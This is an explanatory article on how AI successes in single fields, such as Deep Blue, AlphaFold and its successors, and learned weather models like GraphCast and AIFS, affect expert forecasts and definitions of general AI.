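# How AI successes in single fields affect expert opinion about general AI progress

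## What is a success in one field, and what is a forecast about general AI?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has been uneven from the start. DeepMind, a London laboratory, built AlphaFold to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold does this better than any scientist, but it cannot add two numbers or answer a question in English. Other systems forecast the weather, and in 2026 AI had striking successes in research mathematics. Scientists, AI researchers and professional forecasters have had to decide what such results imply about AI as a whole. If a system can be the best in the world at one task and unable to attempt any other, its success might be evidence only about that task.

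A *domain-specific system*, which much of the literature calls narrow AI, is built and trained for one kind of task. AlphaFold and chess programs are examples. A *general-purpose model* is one that people can use for many kinds of task without rebuilding it. Most current examples are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then translate, write computer code or attempt a proof. A *domain success* is a marked gain in one field by either kind of system.

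The same headline can therefore describe two different events. When AlphaFold gets better at predicting protein structures, it still can't do anything else. But a language model that finds a proof can also draft contracts, and the training that made it better at proofs may also have made it better at contracts. Researchers call this carry-over *transfer*.

People who cite an AI success in one field as evidence may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that the success will change its own field, for example by letting biologists run fewer experiments to find the shapes of proteins. A larger claim is that the method will work in many other fields. The largest is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, is nearer than it seemed.

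One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that the recipe behind AlphaFold (a large neural network, many solved examples, and a clear score for right and wrong) worked equally well on a hundred other scientific problems. The claim about the method would be true, but laboratories would have a hundred excellent domain-specific systems, none of which could solve another's problem. Drawing a conclusion about AGI would take a further premise, for instance that the same research also improves general-purpose models. The recipe also works best on a *checkable task*, one whose answers people can score easily and reliably, as they can a formal proof or a weather forecast that they compare with later observations. Much of the work people do for a living can't be scored this way.

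### The precedent of chess

Chess is a useful case because an expert wrote down his expectation beforehand. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat every human player. He thought a program that could beat anyone would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue could only play chess. It searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters.

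The premise that top-level chess needs general intelligence was wrong. This changed the *likelihood ratio* of a chess win, which is how much more probable the win is if a machine has general intelligence than if it doesn't. On Hofstadter's assumption, a machine without general intelligence should almost never beat Kasparov, so the ratio would have been enormous. Once engineers had shown that fast search was enough, the ratio fell close to one, and observers could learn almost nothing from a win about what machines could do in conversation or in science.

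Critics dismissed the victory as brute force, which fitted an older pattern called the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine does it. Hofstadter's book gives the best-known version, which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described the same pattern in *Machines Who Think* (2004). Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems of AI, but most people now regard them as ordinary engineering.

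The habit can be seen as moving the goalposts out of reluctance to grant machines anything. The chess case also supports a more respectable reading, in which people had used chess as a proxy for something broader and dropped it when Deep Blue showed that the proxy was a bad one. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that playing chess far above human level is not computationally difficult, and that even Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is good at it only by human standards. If they are right, how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how much a machine's success at it reveals.

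### What people mean by AGI

Researchers have disagreed about how much success in a single field matters for about as long as the term AGI has existed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper and that Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. It became popular partly because of Deep Blue. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had settled for single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, regards the term as a pejorative for everyone else's work and points out that many of the "narrow" projects later helped to advance machine intelligence.

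There is no generally accepted definition of general AI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, use the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a stricter definition, which requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Definitions have also become less demanding over time. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term first covered any task a person can do, including making coffee, then only tasks a person can do at a computer, and then only most of the economically valuable computer tasks.

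Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of that year were AGI because they could discuss and attempt such a wide range of things. In a small October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% said that AGI exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

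Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade AI systems on two axes in *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI". *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. *Generality* is the range of tasks over which it reaches a given level of performance. They count only non-physical tasks, including learning new tasks, and judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works. The examples below are theirs, and the right-hand column dates from September 2023.

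| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
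| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

AlphaFold is thus at the highest level of performance but in the column for narrow AI, while the chatbots are in the general column at the lowest level that counts as AI. Under this scheme, improving at a narrow task does not make a system more general. Success in one field also does little for a general-purpose model's rating, which depends on its minimum performance over most tasks. A chatbot that became superhuman at mathematics and improved at nothing else would keep its old rating. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, so they rated them Emerging AGI overall. By contrast, finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not AGI at a given level.

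The generality axis is the weak part of the scheme. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks belong in the test or what share of them a system must pass. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several levels of generality, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that Morris and colleagues treat a system as either narrow or general. Mastering one more kind of task can count as a small step on a scale with several levels, but if there are only two, it doesn't change a system's rating until the system reaches some unstated threshold.

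Later attempts at measurement keep the breadth requirement and make it more explicit. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose comparing a system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They expect that a serious weakness in any one faculty would leave a system unable to do some things that most people can. They also find that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so even after a run of successes in well-tested areas, researchers may know little about a system's abilities in these four.

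Khoja and Hiscott score models on a similar list of ten equally weighted abilities. By their count, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in October 2025, up from 27% for the older GPT-4, and both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The figures are a year old, but mathematics is still one ability of the ten, so a perfect mark in it is worth ten points out of a hundred. They advise judging how near AGI is by where models fall short, which is nearly the opposite of citing a success in one field.

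### How wording moves a date

The longest-running surveys of AI researchers don't use the term AGI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to consider whether such machines are feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts them. HLMI is harder to reach than most versions of AGI because "every task" includes physical work and the machines must also cost less than human workers.

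AI Impacts also asks about the *full automation of labor*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, the dates for all tasks and all occupations should be close together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the autumn 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. The newest round, from December 2024, still shows a gap, with 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

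Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the cause of the gap, and wording may not explain all of it. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the question about occupations followed a series of questions on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people more cautious. The same survey included a cleaner test, which used one definition of HLMI throughout. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability of existing, and the other half gave the probability that it would exist by a given year. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away (roughly 2040), and the second put it 34 years away (roughly 2057). A shift of a few years after a celebrated result is therefore hard to interpret unless the question stayed the same.

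### Whose opinions, and where to find them

The main record of AI researchers' forecasts is that survey series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts writes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues and asks each for three pairs of a year and a probability. It fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year at which the average reaches 50%. That year is the *median forecast* here, and it can differ from the median in the usual sense, which is the middle answer of the group. Portfolio reports that about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

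Successive survey rounds also reach different people, so the forecast date can change without anyone changing their mind. An *update*, in the strict sense, is a change in one person's stated probability or date after new evidence, so observing one requires asking the same person twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, did this for part of its sample and kept the 2016 definition for that group.

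Forecasters provide the most regular record of opinion. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers every month, alongside members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave to the same question in summer 2025 and in spring 2026. The date forecast for AGI can depend heavily on how the question defines it. The article's AGI question defines it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same article instead describes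 AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then gave a year, assuming this happens. The year is a *conditional forecast*, and quoting it without the condition makes AGI sound more certain than the panelists think it is.

The forecasting site Metaculus lets anyone enter a forecast and revise it at any time. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has drawn more than 1,500 forecasters, but they are predicting when AI will pass a short list of tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A success in one field can bring the predicted date forward just by meeting one of these tests.

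Scientists in the field itself leave a less systematic record than either group. Protein chemists, meteorologists and mathematicians comment in journals and interviews, judge contests, and decide whether to use the new tool in their own work. Reporters tend to interview the prominent ones after the event, so it is often hard to learn what they expected beforehand. Still, these scientists are the best judges of whether a result is correct and whether the problem was hard. Their remarks bear mostly on the claim that their field will change. When they also comment on AGI, they are speaking about a subject outside that field.

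## What did AlphaFold show, and what did protein scientists conclude?

Protein structure prediction is a rare case in which a scientist in the field published his expectations before a breakthrough and later explained how wrong they had been. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University who builds his own prediction systems, wrote *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) after AlphaFold's first public test and *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) after its second.

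### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about twenty kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. In the 1950s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded proteins in solution and saw them fold back correctly on their own. He inferred that the sequence of amino acids alone determines the shape. Saplakoglu (2024), in *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It*, lists three questions that grew out of his work: what shape a given sequence will take, how the sequence encodes that shape, and what physical steps the chain takes to reach it. AlphaFold answers the first question but does not simulate the physical steps.

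Finding one protein's structure in the laboratory, such as by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. Experimenters deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. By 2021 they had worked out the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew the sequences of billions.

Computational biologists tried to close the gap with software, and for decades they published claims of success that did not hold up. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis responded in the early 1990s by setting up the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years its organisers hand out sequences whose structures experimenters have recently determined but not published, so nobody can tune a program to the answers. Research groups send in predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures.

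CASP's best-known score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true place. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

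By AlQuraishi's rough guide, random predictions score about 20, those with the right general layout about 50, and those with an accurate layout about 70. Scores climb above 90 only when the small details are also right. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and that the difficult proteins stayed out of reach.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

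AlphaFold 2, the version DeepMind entered in 2020, first searches databases of billions of sequences for evolutionary relatives of the target protein and lines them up, position by position, in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. The alignment contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 85. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 20 would make the two repel each other and might ruin the protein, unless another mutation also reversed the charge at position 85. Surviving relatives therefore tend to differ at both positions or at neither. When two positions vary together across many relatives, they are probably close together in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

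Biologists had this idea long before DeepMind, but their early statistical methods often predicted contacts that did not exist. Saplakoglu reports that the accuracy of contact predictions was between 20% and 24% until the early 2010s, then rose to 47% by 2016 and 70% by 2018. The statistical methods improved first, and academic groups then added deep neural networks.

The alignment then goes into a stack of 48 network blocks, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues call the Evoformer in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). The Evoformer maintains two tables, the alignment itself and one with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. In each block, signs of joint variation in the alignment update the pair table, and the pair table influences which positions the network compares in the alignment. The pair table also has to make geometric sense. If A is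 close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to.

The *structure module* then turns these tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid's piece of the backbone as a rigid body that can move and turn freely. All the pieces start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module shifts and rotates them into place step by step. It mostly ignores the bonds between neighbouring pieces, so it can correct one part of the protein without rearranging the rest. It also places the side chains and estimates how reliable its prediction is at each position.

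The whole network then runs again with its own output as an additional input, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. The first pass and three repeats give 192 intermediate structures, one for each Evoformer block in each pass. The correct shape appears within the first few blocks for some proteins, but for a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the parts until almost the end.

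DeepMind trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank released by 30 April 2018. Training compared the predicted position of each atom with the measured one and adjusted every stage of the network together to reduce the error. Because measured structures are scarce, the team used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the real data. They also hid random entries in the alignments and trained the network to fill them in, so that it would learn how positions vary together without being given a formula. The main training took about a week on 128 specialised processor cores, followed by four days of fine-tuning.

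Much of this comes from general deep learning. *Attention*, which calculates how much each item should influence every other item, comes from language models, as does training by filling in blanks. Computer vision researchers had already retrained networks on their own confident predictions and fed outputs back in for refinement. The alignment of relatives, the rigid backbone pieces and the training archive are specific to proteins, while the triangle rule is ordinary geometry that the team adapted to them. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi argues that the designers' most reusable idea was to build knowledge of the problem into how information flows through the network and let the network learn the rest in training, whereas other groups had tried to impose that knowledge as fixed rules. Another laboratory could apply this idea to a different scientific problem, although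 it could not reuse the trained network.

### The results of 2018 and 2020

The first AlphaFold was simpler. It used a network of the kind used for images to estimate the likely distance between each pair of positions, then a standard optimisation routine to search for a shape that fitted the estimates. DeepMind entered it in CASP13 in 2018 and won the category for proteins with no known structure to copy from. CASP ranks groups by how many standard deviations each prediction is above the average entry, summed over all targets. On this measure AlphaFold scored 52.8 and the next group 36.6, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. This ranking favours a method that succeeds where others fail. AlQuraishi noted that over all categories the runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, was not far behind.

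AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold's advance was about 1.8 times the recent average, or nearly two rounds of normal progress. He did not consider the problem solved. He wrote that if the trend continued, the field might predict the overall layout of most proteins correctly in about four years, though he saw no particular reason why it should continue. He also pointed out that academic groups had made an equally large advance between 2014 and 2016, which received hardly any press coverage. Outsiders who judged the field's progress by the news would have noticed DeepMind's advance but missed the earlier one.

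At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4. It made the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets, while the first AlphaFold had been best on about a third. Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. AlQuraishi had expected a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022, and had privately thought that scores above 90 for most targets would not come until the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he guessed that its score was about 80.

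He looked for reasons to discount the result and found few. He had wondered whether the targets were easy that year, but by the organisers' measure they were harder than in the previous few rounds. He had also worried that a high median might hide some very bad predictions, but only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Two of these were for proteins measured by a technique that often captures floppy molecules, and the other three were for parts of larger complexes, which the system could not take into account. Jumper and colleagues also tested the system outside the contest on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than the training data and had no close match in it. The median error was 1.46 Å, so AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on proteins it had not seen in training.

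AlphaFold 2's main weakness was that its accuracy fell sharply when the alignment contained fewer than about 30 related sequences. It usually needs the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins, although Anfinsen's experiments implied that a single sequence should be enough to determine a protein's structure.

### What protein scientists concluded

In his closing remarks at CASP14, Moult said that AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" the problem. Saplakoglu quotes AlQuraishi as saying that he was in shock and that many people were in denial. But in his essay a few days after the meeting, AlQuraishi reported that most participants seemed to agree with Moult, and that opinion was more divided among people who worked further from structure prediction. The result made parts of the specialists' own research obsolete, so their agreement is stronger evidence than praise from people with nothing at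 stake.

Protein scientists agreed only on a limited conclusion. According to AlQuraishi, AlphaFold 2 could predict the most stable shape of an ordinary single protein chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90% of the time, given a list of related sequences. He called this a solution because he thought that most of what remained, including predicting complexes of several proteins, had become engineering rather than science. An engineering problem may take years and a lot of money to solve, but engineers know what has to be done, whereas nobody working on a scientific problem knows whether there is a way to solve it. He acknowledged that thoughtful people could define "solution" more strictly and disagree.

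Even AlQuraishi did not think AlphaFold 2 had solved protein folding in the literal sense, the physical process by which a chain reaches its shape. He said that might take 5, 10 or 100 years. KDnuggets' *DeepMind’s AlphaFold & the Protein Folding Problem* (2021) called folding "almost entirely unsolved" and criticized many news outlets, and DeepMind's own blog post, for confusing it with structure prediction. The dispute was mostly about the term "protein folding", since both sides accepted the CASP scores and agreed that a correct final shape does not explain how the protein got there.

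Later assessments were similar. In *Starting at Go* (2023), the cell biologist James Rothman praised AlphaFold for making accurate prediction practical for the vast majority of proteins, and stressed that it was built on decades of laboratory work. Paul Adams, a structural biologist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Saplakoglu that AlphaFold "changed everything and nothing". It had made structures easy to obtain, but it could not show how proteins change over time or behave inside a cell. AlQuraishi expected little short-term effect on drug discovery, the subject of many headlines, because most of the cost comes long after researchers need a protein's structure.

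These are all judgements about biology. AlQuraishi also discussed AI, but only where the same approach would work next. He thought DeepMind looked for problems that had a clear objective, a way to score results, and plenty of representative data, and where machine learning was the main difficulty. Protein structure prediction met every condition, which few scientific problems do. He expected protein complexes to come next. Predicting how small molecules bind would be harder, because the data were worse and companies kept much of them private, and after that suitable problems would soon run short. He also thought that DeepMind's way of working was better suited to answering questions than to asking them, and that in most of biology the interesting part is finding the question.

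This is a cautious claim that the method will spread to other fields, and it includes no forecast of AGI. Some AI forecasters and writers on AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, drew broader conclusions from AlphaFold 2 than the protein scientists did.

AlQuraishi knew the problem well, but his forecast was too pessimistic by most of a decade. This could be because machine learning is more powerful than experts thought, which would support the wider conclusions, or because the problem is easier than they thought. AlQuraishi gave some weight to the second explanation, writing that structure prediction had in some ways turned out to be easier than the field anticipated. To the extent that it was easier than it looked, as chess had been, its solution is weaker evidence about other hard problems.

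### Changing shapes and binding molecules

AlphaFold 2 normally predicts one structure per protein, but many proteins switch between shapes as they work. Jumper and colleagues state that the system predicts the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. This is often the protein's shape in a crystal, which may not be the shape that matters in a living cell. Some proteins can refold into a completely different structure. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) report in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* that earlier research found AlphaFold's successes with these proteins came from memorizing structures in its training data.

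Their own experiments concern a newer kind of system. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts the structure of a protein together with the molecules attached to it, such as DNA or a possible drug. Biologists call this *co-folding*. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed the *ligand*, a small molecule that binds to a protein, within 2 Å of its true position about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier system. When researchers specified where on the protein the ligand binds, AlphaFold 3 reached 93%, compared with about 60% for a widely used program that calculates physical forces.

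Masters and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models had learned the physics behind these placements. They took CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, and altered the 11 amino acids that hold the ATP in place. In one version they replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. In a third they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. A model that had learned the physics should have moved the ATP out of a blocked pocket. Most of the models left it there or nearby, in some cases with atoms overlapping. The results were similar for a second enzyme, MEK1, in a form absent from all the models' training data.

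Of the three alterations, the glycine version is the weakest test. When Masters and colleagues ran physical simulations of CDK2, ATP stayed in the unaltered pocket 61% of the time and in the glycine version 42% of the time, so a model that keeps ATP there after the glycine change may not be far wrong. In the other two versions, ATP stayed in the pocket 0% of the time, so the models' answers were clearly unphysical.

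They then repeated all three alterations with AlphaFold 3 on 285 known complexes. Among its more confident predictions, the ligand was in its original position 78% of the time before the changes and 42% to 52% of the time afterwards. AlphaFold 3 showed some sensitivity to chemistry when the team altered the ligand instead. When they added bulky groups to a sugar or reversed the charge on ATP, the model moved the molecule part of the way out of the binding site. Masters and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because a protein with a few altered amino acids still has the same relatives, so the database search probably returns the same alignment and the model gives nearly the same answer.

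Nature seldom changes 11 crucial amino acids at once, so these experiments can't show how often the models fail on realistic problems. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues tested four models on real complexes in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026). Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems that became public after the models' training cutoff of 30 September 2021. For each system, they found the most similar complex in the training data, counting complexes as similar only if they had similar ligands in similar positions in similar pockets. A prediction succeeded if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position and its distances to the surrounding protein atoms were also accurate.

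All four models, including AlphaFold 3, did well on complexes that resembled their training data and much worse on unfamiliar ones. To check whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional physics program the true shape of each pocket and had it put the ligand back. The program did about equally well on both groups. They also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training example, with a little adjustment. This crude method came close to AlphaFold 3 on the familiar complexes when measured by the ligand's position alone. Boltz-2, a later model, was trained on over 25,000 additional structures of the same kind but did no better than its predecessor on unfamiliar complexes.

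By the same measure of similarity, 87% of the complexes in a commonly used version of the benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 was tested closely resemble something in the training data. Its benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how well it handles new molecules, which often interest drug developers.

Škrinjar and colleagues exempt AlphaFold 2 from this criticism because they say it generalised to proteins unlike any in the archive. They argue that it could do so because it drew on evolutionary evidence from billions of sequences, and that no comparable record exists for drug-like molecules. If they are right, DeepMind's approach worked much less well on a neighbouring problem in the same science because less data was available. In 2020, AlQuraishi had predicted difficulties of this kind.

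A model can be useful even when its details are wrong. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers searched for new ligands using AlphaFold 2's structures. They found about as many ligands, of about the same quality, as they did using laboratory structures. Tests on known ligands had suggested that AlphaFold 2's structures would do worse.

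### The end of the AlphaFold team

In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026) adds that some members had left the company and others had moved to different Google projects or to Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug discovery company. John Jumper, who shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold 2, announced in June that he was going to Anthropic. A DeepMind spokesperson said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. DeepMind may have dissolved the team partly because AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little direct revenue.

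The break-up did not surprise Moult. He said that DeepMind had chosen structure prediction because it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded, and had then done what it set out to do. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School whose group did some of the groundwork for AlphaFold, said that she would have done the same, since the job was finished. Both judged AlphaFold as a domain-specific system whose task was done. In Moult's view, the problems that nobody has fully solved still include predicting changing shapes and how molecules bind. He doubted that the break-up would slow research on them, because groups outside DeepMind had already built their own versions of AlphaFold 3.

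## How did machine-learned weather forecasts change meteorologists' minds?

Unlike protein scientists before AlphaFold, who had no reliable way to compute a structure, weather forecasters already had a method that worked well. This method, *numerical weather prediction*, uses equations based on the physical laws that govern how air moves and exchanges heat. A supercomputer divides the atmosphere into a grid, starts from an estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at each point, and solves the equations forward in short time steps. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere at once, so the starting estimate comes from *data assimilation*, which combines the latest observations with a recent short-range forecast.

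Machine-learned forecasts had to compete with physical models that were already strong and still improving. The leading physical model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run since 1979. Better equations, observations and computers have made the IFS steadily more accurate, but each forecast needs a great deal of computing. Physical models also have no direct way to learn from the archive of past weather, so experts have to improve the equations and approximations themselves.

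### How a learned forecast works

Engineers train a learned weather model on a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past global weather. Most use ERA5, which ECMWF produces and distributes for free. ERA5 goes back to 1940, but satellite observations are scarce before about 1980, so most training uses data from 1979 onward.

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes the Google DeepMind model that became the best-known example of machine-learned weather forecasting. The model uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead. It then treats its prediction as the current state and repeats the process, taking 40 steps to produce a ten-day forecast. Each state has 227 values at each of about a million grid points. The network transfers these values to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe, with short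 links between neighbours and long links between distant regions. It passes information along the links 16 times, then converts the result into a change in the values at each point of the original grid.

The team trained GraphCast on the weather of 1979 to 2017 to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and ERA5. They began with single six-hour steps and gradually extended the forecasts to three days, so that the network also trained on inputs containing its own earlier errors. Training took about four weeks on 32 specialised processors. Afterwards, one processor could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

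Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast, on 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is for). GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them. Most of the combinations on which HRES did better were in the stratosphere, which had little weight in GraphCast's training. Without the two highest altitudes, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining combinations.

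Training a model on squared error blurs its forecasts when the future is uncertain, because the average of the possible outcomes has the lowest expected squared error. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, the average is a weak, blurred storm over both areas. HRES simulates one possible future, so its storm stays sharp, but its error is large if the storm goes the other way. To check whether blurring alone explained GraphCast's advantage, Lam and colleagues blurred each model's forecasts by the best amount for that model. GraphCast was still better on 88.0% of the targets.

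A forecaster often needs the range of possible outcomes more than the average. Meteorologists estimate the range with an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting states or model settings. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, built a learned version using diffusion, a technique behind many image generators. GenCast starts from random noise and refines it repeatedly into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, given the two previous states. Different noise leads to a different plausible forecast. The team compared 50 such forecasts with the 50 members of ECMWF's physical ensemble, using the continuous ranked probability score:

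CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − H(z)]² dz

For temperature, F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and H(z) is 0 if z is below the temperature that occurred and 1 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a forecast can get a low score only by putting high probability close to the actual outcome. GenCast scored significantly better than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

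### What experts expected, and what ECMWF did

In February 2021, Schultz, Betancourt and six colleagues at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany considered whether deep learning could completely replace numerical models and data assimilation. In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, they thought it "not inconceivable" that numerical models would one day become obsolete, but wrote that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first. ECMWF published a ten-year roadmap for machine learning the same year. Its later post, *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting*, describes the roadmap as "trying to do the impossible" by predicting where the field would go.

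The models improved quickly. In February 2022, the learned model in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* generally beat the main American physical model but not ECMWF's. DeepMind released its GraphCast results that December.

These early comparisons were open to the objection that developers usually started their models from ERA5, which is not available in real time, and scored them against it too. ECMWF's scientists therefore ran the learned model Pangu-Weather from the same starting states as the IFS. In *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) found that beyond three days its errors were about as low as those of the operational IFS, although its grid was about three times as coarse. They also checked temperature forecasts against weather station measurements. They called the results "very promising" and wrote that a new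 paradigm was emerging, but noted that the forecasts were too smooth, that their bias grew with lead time, and that they predicted the strength of tropical cyclones poorly.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also described a shift in forecasting from deduction to induction. A physical model derives its forecast from the laws of physics and a starting state, while a learned model produces an outcome that is plausible given past weather. They saw a risk that a learned model would fail on extreme events absent from its training data, and said experienced forecasters would have to help judge its practical value.

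Less than two years later, on 25 February 2025, ECMWF put its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into service. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physical models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The University of Reading's *ECMWF AI forecasts become operational* (2025) quotes the meteorologist Andrew Charlton-Perez calling the launch "a huge milestone". ECMWF added a 51-member ensemble version on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025).

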